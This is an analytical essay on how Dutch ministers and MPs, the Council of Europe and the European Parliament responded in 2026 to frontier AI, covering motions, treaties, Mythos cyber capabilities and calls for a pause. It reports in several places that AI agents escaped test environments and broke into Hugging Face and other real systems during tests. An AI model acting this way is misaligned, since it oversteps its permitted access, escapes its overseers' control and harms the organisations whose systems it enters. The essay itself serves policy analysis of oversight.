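Dutch members of parliament argued much more directly about advanced AI in 2026. The Netherlands is one of 27 EU member states and may not be typical, but its ministers have to answer questions in writing, which leaves a clear record of the government's views. MPs can also propose non-binding motions asking the government to act.

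In June the committee on public expenditure asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop or further regulate development. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, replied on 16 June in *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en de impact op toekomstige generaties* (Aerdts 2026). She called the AI Act the main framework for regulating AI and said there was no limit at which development would be banned, though the EU could adapt the Act's risk categories later. The cabinet was not planning for any single scenario, she wrote, but would follow developments closely and decide how to respond as their effects emerged.

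This is an accurate account of the law and a sensible way to deal with changes in schools or the labour market, but it is a poor plan for loss of control, because the first serious effect might be irreversible.

The same committee asked whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing or able to regulate them. Aerdts thought it did not, and cited the AI Act as proof. The answer came four days after an event that made many MPs worry about this dependence.

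On 12 June Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models following an American export control decision. Two MPs from the Dutch liberal party D66 sent the government a long list of questions. Aerdts (2026) replied on 31 August, after the restrictions had ended, in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*. She confirmed that the government had received no warning and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. She expected little damage to Dutch business because good alternatives were available, but would discuss preparations for another cut-off only in confidence.

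Other MPs concluded that Europe needed frontier models of its own. Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the government to take the lead with European partners in providing the computing power, research and talent these models would need. The cabinet agreed with the aim but wanted the market to finance the planned AI "gigafactories" in full.

A European model would make the Dutch less dependent on decisions in Washington, and an EU regulator could inspect its developer more easily. It would not by itself make such models any easier to control, and it would add another competitor to the race that Lord Hunt described in the House of Lords. Laurens Dassen, who leads the pro-European party Volt, seems to have wanted both stronger European AI and stricter rules. On 18 June he published a policy paper on how politicians should steer AI. In its reply, which 1848.nl's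 *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026) reproduces, the government thanked him and agreed that the country should keep control over AI's effects.

Dassen also wanted EU leaders to hold an extra summit solely on AI, but the cabinet saw no need for one. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*, Dassen (2026) called this view an inaccurate reading of events and asked the government to press European Council president António Costa for a summit on AI's effects on the economy, security and society.

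### From hostile users to autonomous systems

Earlier in 2026, before the break-ins by AI agents, the Dutch government acknowledged in answers published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that far-reaching autonomy, and the ability to interact with other software and hardware, could make a model a systemic risk. The break-ins changed the questions MPs asked, and in the summer members of D66 and the Christian Democrats asked about models that had escaped their test environments and broken into organisations. Aerdts (2026) postponed the answers in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*, saying that the questions concerned very recent developments and required further analysis by the bodies involved.

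In the Dutch Senate, Peter Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals put questions to five members of the government on 25 September (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*). He asked whether the incident at Hugging Face had changed an assessment that the Dutch intelligence and counter-terrorism services made in December 2024. The services had judged that AI capable of taking control over people was not a threat to national security for the time being and was very unlikely to become one. They expected the danger in the following years to come mainly from people who deliberately misused AI.

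Nicolaï then found a gap in the government's draft law on the intelligence services. The draft gives the domestic service, the AIVD, the task of investigating organisations and people who seem to endanger the state through their aims or activities. He described an AI agent that attacks a Dutch power grid during a legitimate test, though nobody at the company intended it, and asked whether the AIVD would investigate the company, its engineers, the system or the computers it runs on. He also asked whether the service could start an urgent investigation if an autonomous system suddenly attacked vital infrastructure, and which Dutch or European body had the power to stop it.

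These are good questions because they don't depend on any prediction about superintelligence. They also concern national security, where the Dutch parliament is free to change the law. An investigator could perhaps treat the company's carelessness as the dangerous "activity", so the gap may be smaller than Nicolaï feared. But a service that looks for hostile people could easily overlook a careless company at first.

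Chris Stoffer, who leads the small Protestant party SGP, raised the risk of human extinction directly. *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (Aerdts, 2026) shows that his questions of 10 September followed news reports about an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and another employee who thought that AI might wipe out humanity. The reply came on 26 October. The same day, *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (Cedar News, 2026) reported that the cabinet opposed a ban on superintelligent AI. The cabinet acknowledged the concerns and did not rule out that rapid progress could eventually create risks that would disrupt society. The government, which in June had declined to plan for any one scenario, now accepted that a very bad one was possible, but its policy stayed much the same.

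Three days later, a different ban drew broad support in the lower house. Volt and the Christian Democrats wanted the government to stop primary school pupils from using generative AI, and MPs from eight other parties signed the motion, according to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil generatieve AI verbieden voor basisschoolleerlingen* (2026). They worried that children would not learn to think for themselves. New curriculum goals, however, expect the same children to learn to interact responsibly with an AI system.

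Dutch politicians may be more willing to support the school ban than a ban on superintelligence because the school ban is within their power, costs little and has obvious beneficiaries, whereas a Dutch ban on superintelligence would affect almost none of the companies trying to build it. This is a simpler explanation than that they care more about schooling than about extinction.

Dutch MPs have also proposed intermediate measures. In September 2025 Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, proposed a council of independent experts to warn the government about AI, because it had a "blind spot" for the subject. On 9 November 2026 Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*, asked for a legal framework to determine who is liable when AI models cause economic or social damage. The motion calls Dutch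 criminal law inadequate, although compensation is mainly a matter of civil law. The request is still practical, because the EU withdrew its liability directive and left this area largely to national parliaments.

### The Brussels meeting and the call for red lines

The European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee invited members of national parliaments, including those of countries hoping to join the EU, to a meeting in Brussels on 14 April 2026 to discuss, among other things, a possible international convention on AI. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek MEP from the EPP, was to present a draft report in which he called parliamentary involvement indispensable to any such global process, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

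The European Parliament's draft programme, *The institutional aspects of Artificial Intelligence in the context of European integration* (2026), allowed three hours for opening speeches and three panels. The panels covered the convention, a proposed AI observatory at the European Parliament, and the effect of AI on elections. The meeting was an exchange of views, so participants could not commit their parliaments to anything. They had about an hour for each subject, which was hardly enough to work out what a convention should prohibit.

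The appeal for international "red lines", launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses of AI that nobody should permit. Its more than 200 prominent signatories included two MEPs: Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs on the AI Act, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green. Armangau (2025), in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders in call*, lists some uses that the campaign suggested prohibiting, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, carry out mass surveillance or impersonate people. The campaign did not insist on any particular list.

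The signatories gave loss of human control as one reason for the appeal. They welcomed the AI Act but thought that national and EU rules could not control a technology that crosses borders, and they wanted an independent body to make sure states kept to the limits. Benifei's signature carries some weight because he knew from experience what the EU's own law left out. But because the appeal left the list of red lines open, people who would disagree about almost every actual prohibition could sign it. As of December 2026, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

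### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The international treaty is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. European states have signed it, as have the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but it is not yet in force.

Article 4 requires each state to ensure that AI activities, from design to use, are consistent with its human rights obligations. Article 5 requires measures to protect access to public debate and to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions. Other articles require remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and a process for assessing and reducing risks. Article 16 also requires states to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to each state. Because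 this provision concerns uses, it does not directly cover the development of a very capable model.

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, Article 3 of the Council of Europe's published text requires a state to "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose. The state can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take other suitable measures, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join.

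Three declarations show how much this choice matters. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, reproduces them:

- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to the activities of private companies.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".
- The EU will apply them through the AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them.

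The EU's version does not mention companies that are still developing a system. The same gap in the AI Act has led lawyers to argue about whether it covers a model that escapes during testing. The treaty itself is clearer, exempting research on systems not yet available for use unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records during a test would presumably be covered, at least in a country that has accepted the treaty's obligations for private companies.

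States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security exemption as a blanket one and the vague duty for private companies as a threat to legal certainty. The wording is partly the result of who took part in the negotiations. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's approach to private companies cannot be understood without understanding those negotiations. A stricter text might have been better law but might have lost signatures, especially that of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

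The Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved the draft treaty on 18 April 2024 but regretted the imbalance in its treatment of public and private bodies, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The vote was only advisory, and governments kept the imbalance in the final treaty.

The European Parliament could veto the EU's membership but could not amend the text. MEPs consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, which cleared the way for ratification. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the vote as approval of the EU's signature, but the EU had already signed in 2024. The same article notes that the AI Act already sets a higher standard inside the EU. The vote therefore added very little to what companies there must do, and its main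 value was as an example to other countries.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, Albania became the 21st signatory (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is the only party that Overheid.nl lists as having ratified, and it is not a member state. At least three of the next four ratifications must therefore come from member states, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

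The EU joined the Council of Europe's AI convention as a single party, and none of its 27 member countries has signed in its own name, so the German, French and Italian parliaments have had no ratification to vote on.

### The Assembly and "super AI"

The Assembly's report on AI and democracy, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), went further than the treaty. Its rapporteur was Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member of the centre-right group. The report lists three hearings in 2025. The witnesses were a political philosopher, four representatives from Palantir, Mistral and OpenAI, and a lawyer for non-profit organisations. None specialised in loss of control. The report also drew on an AI conference that the Assembly held with the UK Parliament in London that December.

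Most of the report deals with disinformation, deepfakes, biased data and the power of large technology companies. Bergamini calls rule by a conscious "super AI" just a hypothesis, and wants politicians to watch what existing systems are doing to democracy. She classes today's AI as "narrow", able to do only specific tasks, although EU law calls some current models general-purpose.

She is more alarmed in her chapter on geopolitics, where she writes that a country that achieved general or super AI would threaten its rivals as never before, and that super AI might be impossible to control. She mentions a proposed system of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival project that came too close to dominance. She also suggests using nuclear treaties as a model, and cites the red lines appeal and an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

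The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted the resolution *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* on 24 June 2026. The resolution warns that a super AI could surpass human abilities, perhaps become conscious and escape human control, "with disastrous consequences". Consciousness is irrelevant here, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer did not need it. The resolution also asks states to consider "clear red lines on the development of certain technologies" and a moratorium on developing super AI. The final text kept this clause from the committee's draft and added material on other matters, such as AI in search engines and Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

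The resolution is stronger evidence than a signature or a speech, because members of national parliaments adopted a collective position on AI development itself. But only one of its 26 numbered requests to states concerns the moratorium, and that request is only to "consider" it. Another is for "greater tolerance of controlled risk-taking". Some members may well have voted for the passages on deepfakes without thinking much about superintelligence. The Council of Europe's own news item, *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026), does not mention the moratorium.

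The Assembly also asked states to consider creating a global body solely to oversee AI, and encouraged national parliaments to set up permanent AI committees, as Ireland had done. Because the Assembly adopted a resolution rather than a recommendation, the Council of Europe's ministers did not have to reply. Since then, the Dutch cabinet has opposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and the British government has declined to support one.

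## 2026: the European Parliament responds to frontier models

The European Parliament is the only parliament in the EU that can help amend the AI Act. It did so once in 2026, with the AI Omnibus, which left the rules for frontier models almost unchanged. Otherwise, MEPs dealt with those models through meetings, letters, debates and a resolution in November.

### The February meeting with Stuart Russell

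In late February, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, met MEPs in Brussels. "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control," he told them. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, asked them to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He called the AI Act important but said it was not designed for the existential risk from a race to build such systems.

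Four MEPs replied, according to the campaign's own account, PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the centre-right EPP, told Fournes that he shared his worries and that "if we don't regulate the pace of development something terrible might happen". Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, went furthest, saying that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development". She wanted to work on a framework with the heads of AI companies, since they were warning about AI themselves. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs on the AI Act, said that loss of control was a real threat that politicians had to deal with. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Socialist and a vice-president of the Parliament, thought AI needed a global approach, in which the EU could still influence how governments regulate it.

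None of the four promised to vote for a pause, at least in the remarks PauseAI quotes. Bricmont described a trend without saying what she would do about it. PauseAI was writing about its own event and probably chose the most favourable remarks, and the article does not mention how many MEPs came or whether any disagreed. Kolář's comment is the most informative, because his group was then pressing for fewer burdens on AI companies.

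Some of the figures cited at the meeting were shaky. Russell said most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 with 2,778 people, the median answer for advanced AI in general was 5%, although 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least 10%. Benifei said the International Monetary Fund expected AI to replace 60% of roles in advanced economies, but the IMF had written in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs there, and that roughly half of those might benefit. The real figures are worrying enough, and politicians who repeat inflated ones make it easier for opponents to dismiss what they say.

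### What Mythos could do, and who could use it

Most software contains mistakes its makers have not noticed, and some of these mistakes let an outsider read private files or take over a machine. Finding such a flaw and writing a program to exploit it used to take a specialist weeks or months. Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in spring 2026, could do both much faster. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal MEP who had negotiated the EU's main cybersecurity law, called its ability to find and exploit hidden flaws unprecedented. He was referring to flaws in the software that runs banks, power grids and governments, according to ALDE Party's *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (2026).

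There was independent evidence for politicians' descriptions of the new weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), noted that in April Mythos had been the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two newer OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest test network.

The EU lacked access to Mythos because Anthropic had limited its release. The British institute received the model for testing, but apparently no EU body did.

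Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws as well as attackers can. A bank with access can search its own systems and repair the flaws before anyone else finds them. Limiting the release held criminals back for a while, but it gave the organisations on Anthropic's list a head start. Europeans would get some of the benefit, for example when an American company repaired an operating system they also use, but software written for a European hospital or power grid might go unexamined.

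### The committee debate of 6 May

The Parliament's internal market committee debated the cybersecurity risks of Mythos and similar models. Anthropic refused to take part, and members of Renew Europe and The Left said they regretted this, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

The MEPs disagreed about what the problem was. Pablo Arias Echeverría, a Spanish member of the EPP, worried that "many people" could already use such models, and asked how the Commission would prevent their use for political ends. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to build its own models for defence. She also wanted the EU to apply its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, sooner than planned. Gheorghe Piperea, a Romanian conservative, feared that a model like Mythos might hallucinate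 and so create conflicts where none existed.

Leïla Chaibi of The Left expected developers, including some in China, to publish open models with similar abilities within six to twelve months. If she was right, neither Anthropic's caution nor the AI Act would protect Europe for long, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

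Groothuis said most of the danger came from old software that organisations had never replaced. "That's where hackers live," he said, and he asked the Commission to give companies clear guidance on getting rid of it. Replacing it would help against any attacker, with or without AI, but it would take years in many hospitals and public offices, and Groothuis thought Europe had only months.

Two officials replied for the Commission. Despina Spanou said the EU's cybersecurity rules were "designed to be future-proof" and that the task now was to apply them properly. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, pointed to the enforcement powers her office would gain on 2 August.

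Sioli described the law correctly, but her powers were of little help with what several MEPs wanted. The AI Office gets access to a model to evaluate it, which does not allow a hospital to use the model to search its own systems. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, so it was doubtful whether the office could demand anything if Anthropic released a model only to selected users elsewhere.

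About thirty MEPs made a more precise request in a letter, asking for a plan to reduce the risks and for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to Mythos. ENISA could have used the model to look for flaws in software that many European organisations use. ENISA's director of operations, Hans de Vries, had told the committee to expect more attacks and more software problems.

### The plenary debate of 19 May

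Two weeks later the whole Parliament discussed cybersecurity. Speakers from the EPP, the Socialists, Renew and The Left asked for a new European strategy on the threat from AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. They wanted much of the strategy to deal with Europe's dependence on American companies.

Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP, wanted the EU to prioritise European companies and to deal with American ones only on reciprocal terms. Chaibi called European law insufficient and asked for investment in companies such as Mistral before it was "too late". Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate who sits with the Greens, wanted access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a European "AI defence shield" built with Mistral's technology. Benifei, who had spoken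 about loss of control in February, now said Europe needed "equivalent firepower".

The groups to the right of the EPP shared the worry about dependence. Beata Szydło, a former Polish prime minister, regretted that Europe was losing the AI race. Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, a Czech member of the Patriots, thought money should go to infrastructure protection, security tests and practical exercises. According to The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up*, apparently about the same debate, the left clearly differed from the right over remedies, wanting new European agencies and shared defence forces, while the right preferred to rely on national industry. Diego Solier, a Spanish member of the conservative ECR, said that regulation was not what Europe needed. The magazine sympathises with the right and complains that every crisis ends in calls for another EU body, but the split it describes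 fits the speeches in Agence Europe's report.

Elena Kountoura, a Greek member of The Left, said models with offensive cyber abilities "must not be freely accessible without supervision". Anthropic's limited release already roughly met this demand, although the company itself did the supervising and chose the users. Kountoura's call for restricted access is compatible with Gregorová's demand that the EU get access to such a model if a public authority decides who qualifies, but nobody Agence Europe quotes proposed such an authority.

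MEPs reasonably connected danger with dependence when discussing cyberattacks, because Europe's defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and a foreign company or government may refuse to supply them. The connection is much weaker for loss of control. If people cannot reliably direct a very capable model, it makes little difference whether Anthropic or Mistral trained it. No speaker in Agence Europe's report asked for a limit on how capable models may become.

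Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, accepted that the new models made sophisticated attacks easier and found flaws faster than any human expert. But she maintained that the EU already had the laws it needed, including the AI Act and NIS2, the cybersecurity law that Groothuis had negotiated. She promised a list of actions within weeks and said the Commission would consider doing more if necessary.

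She had a point about NIS2, which many governments had been slow to write into national law. Renew itself asked for faster implementation as well as a new strategy. Another law that governments implemented late would not have made anyone safer. But NIS2 puts duties on the organisations that hackers attack. It does not give those organisations the tools to find their flaws before hackers do, or affect the developers of the models.

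### The American export controls and the letter on a new committee

MEPs held another debate in June, after American export controls had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In May, Europe's dependence had mostly meant waiting for a company's permission to use a model, but now a decision in Washington could also cut European customers off from a model they were already using.

The cut-off also exposed a weakness in the AI Act. The Commission's strongest power is to order a dangerous model off the EU market, but it will be reluctant to do so if European companies rely on that model and have no equal substitute, because the order would hurt them as well as the developer. Better European alternatives would therefore make the Act more credible.

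In the same month, Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, asked Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups for a standing committee on AI and robotics. The president and group leaders would have to propose such a committee to the plenary. The 45 signatories included five of Parliament's vice-presidents. Sixteen signatories belonged to the EPP, 15 to the Socialists, nine to Renew and four to The Left, and one belonged to no group. None came from the Greens or the groups to the right of the EPP.

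The signatories wanted the committee to follow the technology, strengthen oversight, develop a European strategy and help adapt the law in time. They compared the contest between the United States and China over AI to earlier struggles for strategic supremacy, and they mentioned artificial general intelligence and eventually superintelligence as possible prizes. They warned about job losses, medical errors and autonomous weapons, which might lower the threshold for going to war. They did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of a superintelligence whoever built it. (Two of the letter's web references still carry a tag from Copilot, the chatbot made by Microsoft, which is an odd detail in a letter about strategic autonomy.)

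There is a good case for such a committee, because work on AI is spread over several committees and none of them has frontier models as its main subject. Its supporters promised that it would not displace the work of the existing committees, but they did not resolve how it could amend legislation without taking some of those committees' power. If it cannot amend legislation, it will resemble the special committee on AI of 2020 to 2022. This unresolved difficulty may be one reason why none of the four sitting MEPs who led on the AI Act or its revision (Benifei, Voss, Kokalari and McNamara) signed the letter.

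### The alarm of September and von der Leyen's speech

Public concern about AI rose sharply at the end of the summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered real outside systems during security tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then called for slower development of the most capable models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

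Commission President Ursula von der Leyen adopted this idea in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

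Three years earlier, she had read MEPs the statement on extinction signed by the heads of the AI companies and asked for a panel of experts. This time she asked for AI development itself to slow down, which no Commission president had done before in such an address. Both times, her warning came largely from the industry. The commitment Euronews reports was to cooperation, and the legislation MEPs considered at the same session covered subjects such as emissions trading and defence, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) by Parliament's research service, EPRS. The AI Act contains no power to slow down the training of a model.

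MEPs gave the speech a mixed reception. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that sceptics pointed out that most of the world's leading AI developers are outside Europe. Von der Leyen's chosen partners do little to change this. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company, but most other frontier developers are in the United States and China.

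At the February meeting, Fournes argued that Europe has more influence than it thinks. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from ASML in the Netherlands and contain optics made by Carl Zeiss in Germany. He also pointed to the EU's data protection law, which changed company practices worldwide without American participation, and to the Paris climate agreement, which other countries built despite years of American resistance.

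The two precedents are weaker than the point about chips. Companies obeyed the data protection law because they wanted to serve European customers, so the law took effect when they offered a service. But a company can train a model and lose control of it without offering it to anyone in Europe. Under the Paris agreement, each country sets its own target. This would be a poor way to organise a pause, because any country that set itself a generous limit could overtake the rest.

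ASML gives Europe bargaining power, but the EU's institutions cannot use it freely because the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on the company's export licences. Refusing to sell new machines would not quickly slow anyone down, because chipmakers could carry on with the ones they already own. It would also hurt the whole electronics industry and very likely provoke Washington. The threat of a refusal could still be useful in a negotiation over limits.

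The American position was the larger obstacle. According to PauseAI, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said at a summit in India that February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The EU could still curtail AI, but it would need American agreement to achieve much.

### The October debate on global rules

On 22 October MEPs debated in Strasbourg how the world should govern AI. Almost everyone wanted international cooperation, and several speakers compared AI's possible dangers to those of nuclear weapons. The table gives the main proposals and arguments that Soares reported.

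| Speaker | Group | Proposal or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens | A binding treaty on restraint that includes the United States and China |
| Axel Voss | EPP | International inspections, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Alexandra Geese | Greens | Binding rules instead of reliance on what company heads write |
| Alex Agius Saliba | Socialists | A global forum with the United States, China and other technological powers |
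| Michael McNamara | Renew Europe | Talks with China as well as with the United States |
| Arba Kokalari | EPP | Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the rules |

Lagodinsky asked for "a strategic AI restraint treaty", like past arms-control agreements. In May he had wanted a European AI shield. The two ideas are compatible, since countries have often armed and negotiated at the same time. He proposed to start from the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the G7 governments agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. That gives negotiators a text to work from, but China, which is not in the G7, had no part in writing it. The backers of the red lines appeal that Lagodinsky had signed preferred the United Nations, where they hoped to get a resolution by the end of 2026 and then start treaty negotiations, Euronews reported.

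Voss made the most concrete proposal. He wanted an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. He also wanted mandatory testing before systems reach the market, a duty to report incidents, and liability. Although he had warned in 2024 against the EU becoming the world's authority for parking tickets, the proposal fits his concern for European industry, because rules that also bind American and Chinese companies would not put European ones at a disadvantage.

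Pre-market testing would not cover everything that had alarmed people that autumn. Some of the break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, so an inspection shortly before commercial release would have come too late. The nuclear agency inspects the places where states handle nuclear material, long before anyone could finish a weapon. An AI agency closely modelled on it would have to inspect data centres and training runs, which companies would resist much more strongly than a test of a finished product.

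Geese said the technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay. She also cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had warned in 2024 that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight. She was right that a company can easily withdraw a promise. But Amodei's call still helped her case, because a company will find it harder to oppose a binding limit after its head has publicly asked everyone to slow down. Agius Saliba also rejected self-regulation, and he criticised plans to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. The Council had agreed its position on those plans the day before.

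McNamara said, "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with," and named China. Others tended to avoid this conclusion. Europe's cooperation on AI safety had mostly been with friendly countries, and von der Leyen had proposed more cooperation of this kind in September.

Kokalari said that Europe "must also lead in developing AI" if it wanted to shape the rules. The history of nuclear arms control partly supports her. The countries that negotiated limits on nuclear missiles were those that had them, and Europe would be in a stronger position if it had a company at the frontier. A country without the technology can still put a proposal on the agenda, but it can't make the leading powers accept it. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it proposed the 1961 UN resolution that prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty followed only once the United States and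 the Soviet Union both wanted one.

Lagodinsky replied to Kokalari by pointing to agents that had escaped their test environments and to models' growing ability to hack. The two disagreed about timing. Kokalari thought Europe would gain influence first and use it for better rules later. Lagodinsky feared that dangerous models would arrive before Europe caught up, in which case that influence would come too late to prevent the harm.

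Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who answered, listed bodies where governments already discuss AI, including the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe. He said the EU wanted to advance work on evaluating models and verifying what others do with them. This was a useful offer, because verification is essential for any treaty like the one Lagodinsky and Voss wanted. The rest of the debate, on compensation for victims, repeated the old dispute over the AI Liability Directive.

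### The resolution of 12 November

By then the constitutional affairs committee had approved a text that called for a worldwide agreement. The rapporteur for the text was Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the EPP. Cretalive's *Ευρωπαϊκό Κοινοβούλιο* (2026), a Greek news report of 13 October, announced the committee's vote. On 12 November the plenary adopted the resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions.

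MEPs called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security and society, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) lists this among many requests, most of them about democracy and public administration. MEPs also said that AI should not replace human political responsibility or take political decisions automatically. They asked the EU to reform its electoral law and add rights to its Charter of Fundamental Rights, to protect people's identity and likeness and to give them clearer information about how automated systems influence decisions. They wanted EU institutions to give priority to European AI tools.

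The idea of a treaty predated the summer's incidents. In March, before the debates about Mythos, Kefalogiannis (2026) compared AI to mid-twentieth-century nuclear technology in his draft report, *σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. He called for timely negotiations on a global convention, but in the next paragraph he asked only for further consideration of one. By November the nuclear comparison had become a specific model, non-proliferation. The year's events may have encouraged MEPs to go further, but a rapporteur's first draft often becomes more definite as other groups amend it.

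Nuclear non-proliferation is an awkward model for what MEPs wanted. Under the 1968 treaty, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being in return for promising to negotiate disarmament. The other parties gave up the right to acquire them, accepted inspections and got access to peaceful nuclear technology.

If governments drew the same line around today's most capable AI models, American and Chinese companies would keep theirs and Europe would promise not to build any. But in the same resolution, MEPs asked the EU to "scale up European technology" and achieve strategic autonomy at every stage from chips to applications. Governments could instead draw the line at something nobody has built yet, such as superintelligence. Every country would then give up the same thing, which would be fairer and suit Europe better, but it would be a general ban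 rather than non-proliferation. According to The Brussels Times, MEPs did not choose between the two. Their phrase about technologies with security and societal implications could cover almost any powerful technology.

The other main proposal was an AI observatory inside the Parliament. It would help committees evaluate AI laws after they take effect and study how AI changes democratic processes and the balance between the EU's institutions. Kefalogiannis wanted it to be permanent and to attend meetings of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate how they apply the AI Act. Under his draft, it would have no regulatory or enforcement powers and must not duplicate the AI Office. It would also have to be budget-neutral, so it would rely on the Parliament's existing staff and expertise.

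Such a unit could help MEPs ask the Commission better questions, for example about what the AI Office has done with the information it demanded from companies. This would be useful because MEPs depend heavily on what the Commission and the industry tell them. But evaluating a frontier model takes specialists and computing power, which Parliament would have to pay for. The observatory would also do less than the standing committee that 45 MEPs had asked for, since officials can advise but only a committee of MEPs can draw political attention to a subject or prepare a vote on it.

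The draft has no passage on loss of control. Its examples of systemic risk are job losses and false information that AI systems produce by mistake. It includes no call for a pause, a limit on model capabilities, a power to stop training runs or an inspectorate like the one Voss proposed, and no call to change the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models or revive the liability directive. The Brussels Times mentions none of these in its account of the adopted text either. A committee on constitutional affairs would concentrate on elections and institutions, so these gaps are not evidence that MEPs rejected the ideas. But after a year of warnings about models that can break into computer networks, the one position on AI that the whole Parliament adopted in response, or at least afterwards, was mainly about other subjects.

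The vote is also hard to interpret because the resolution covers so much. Counting abstentions, 68% of those who voted supported it, compared with 72% in March for the EU's membership of the Council of Europe's AI convention, based on the figures in Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*. Some of the MEPs behind the drop may dislike global treaties on AI, but others may have objected to changing the Charter or the electoral law.

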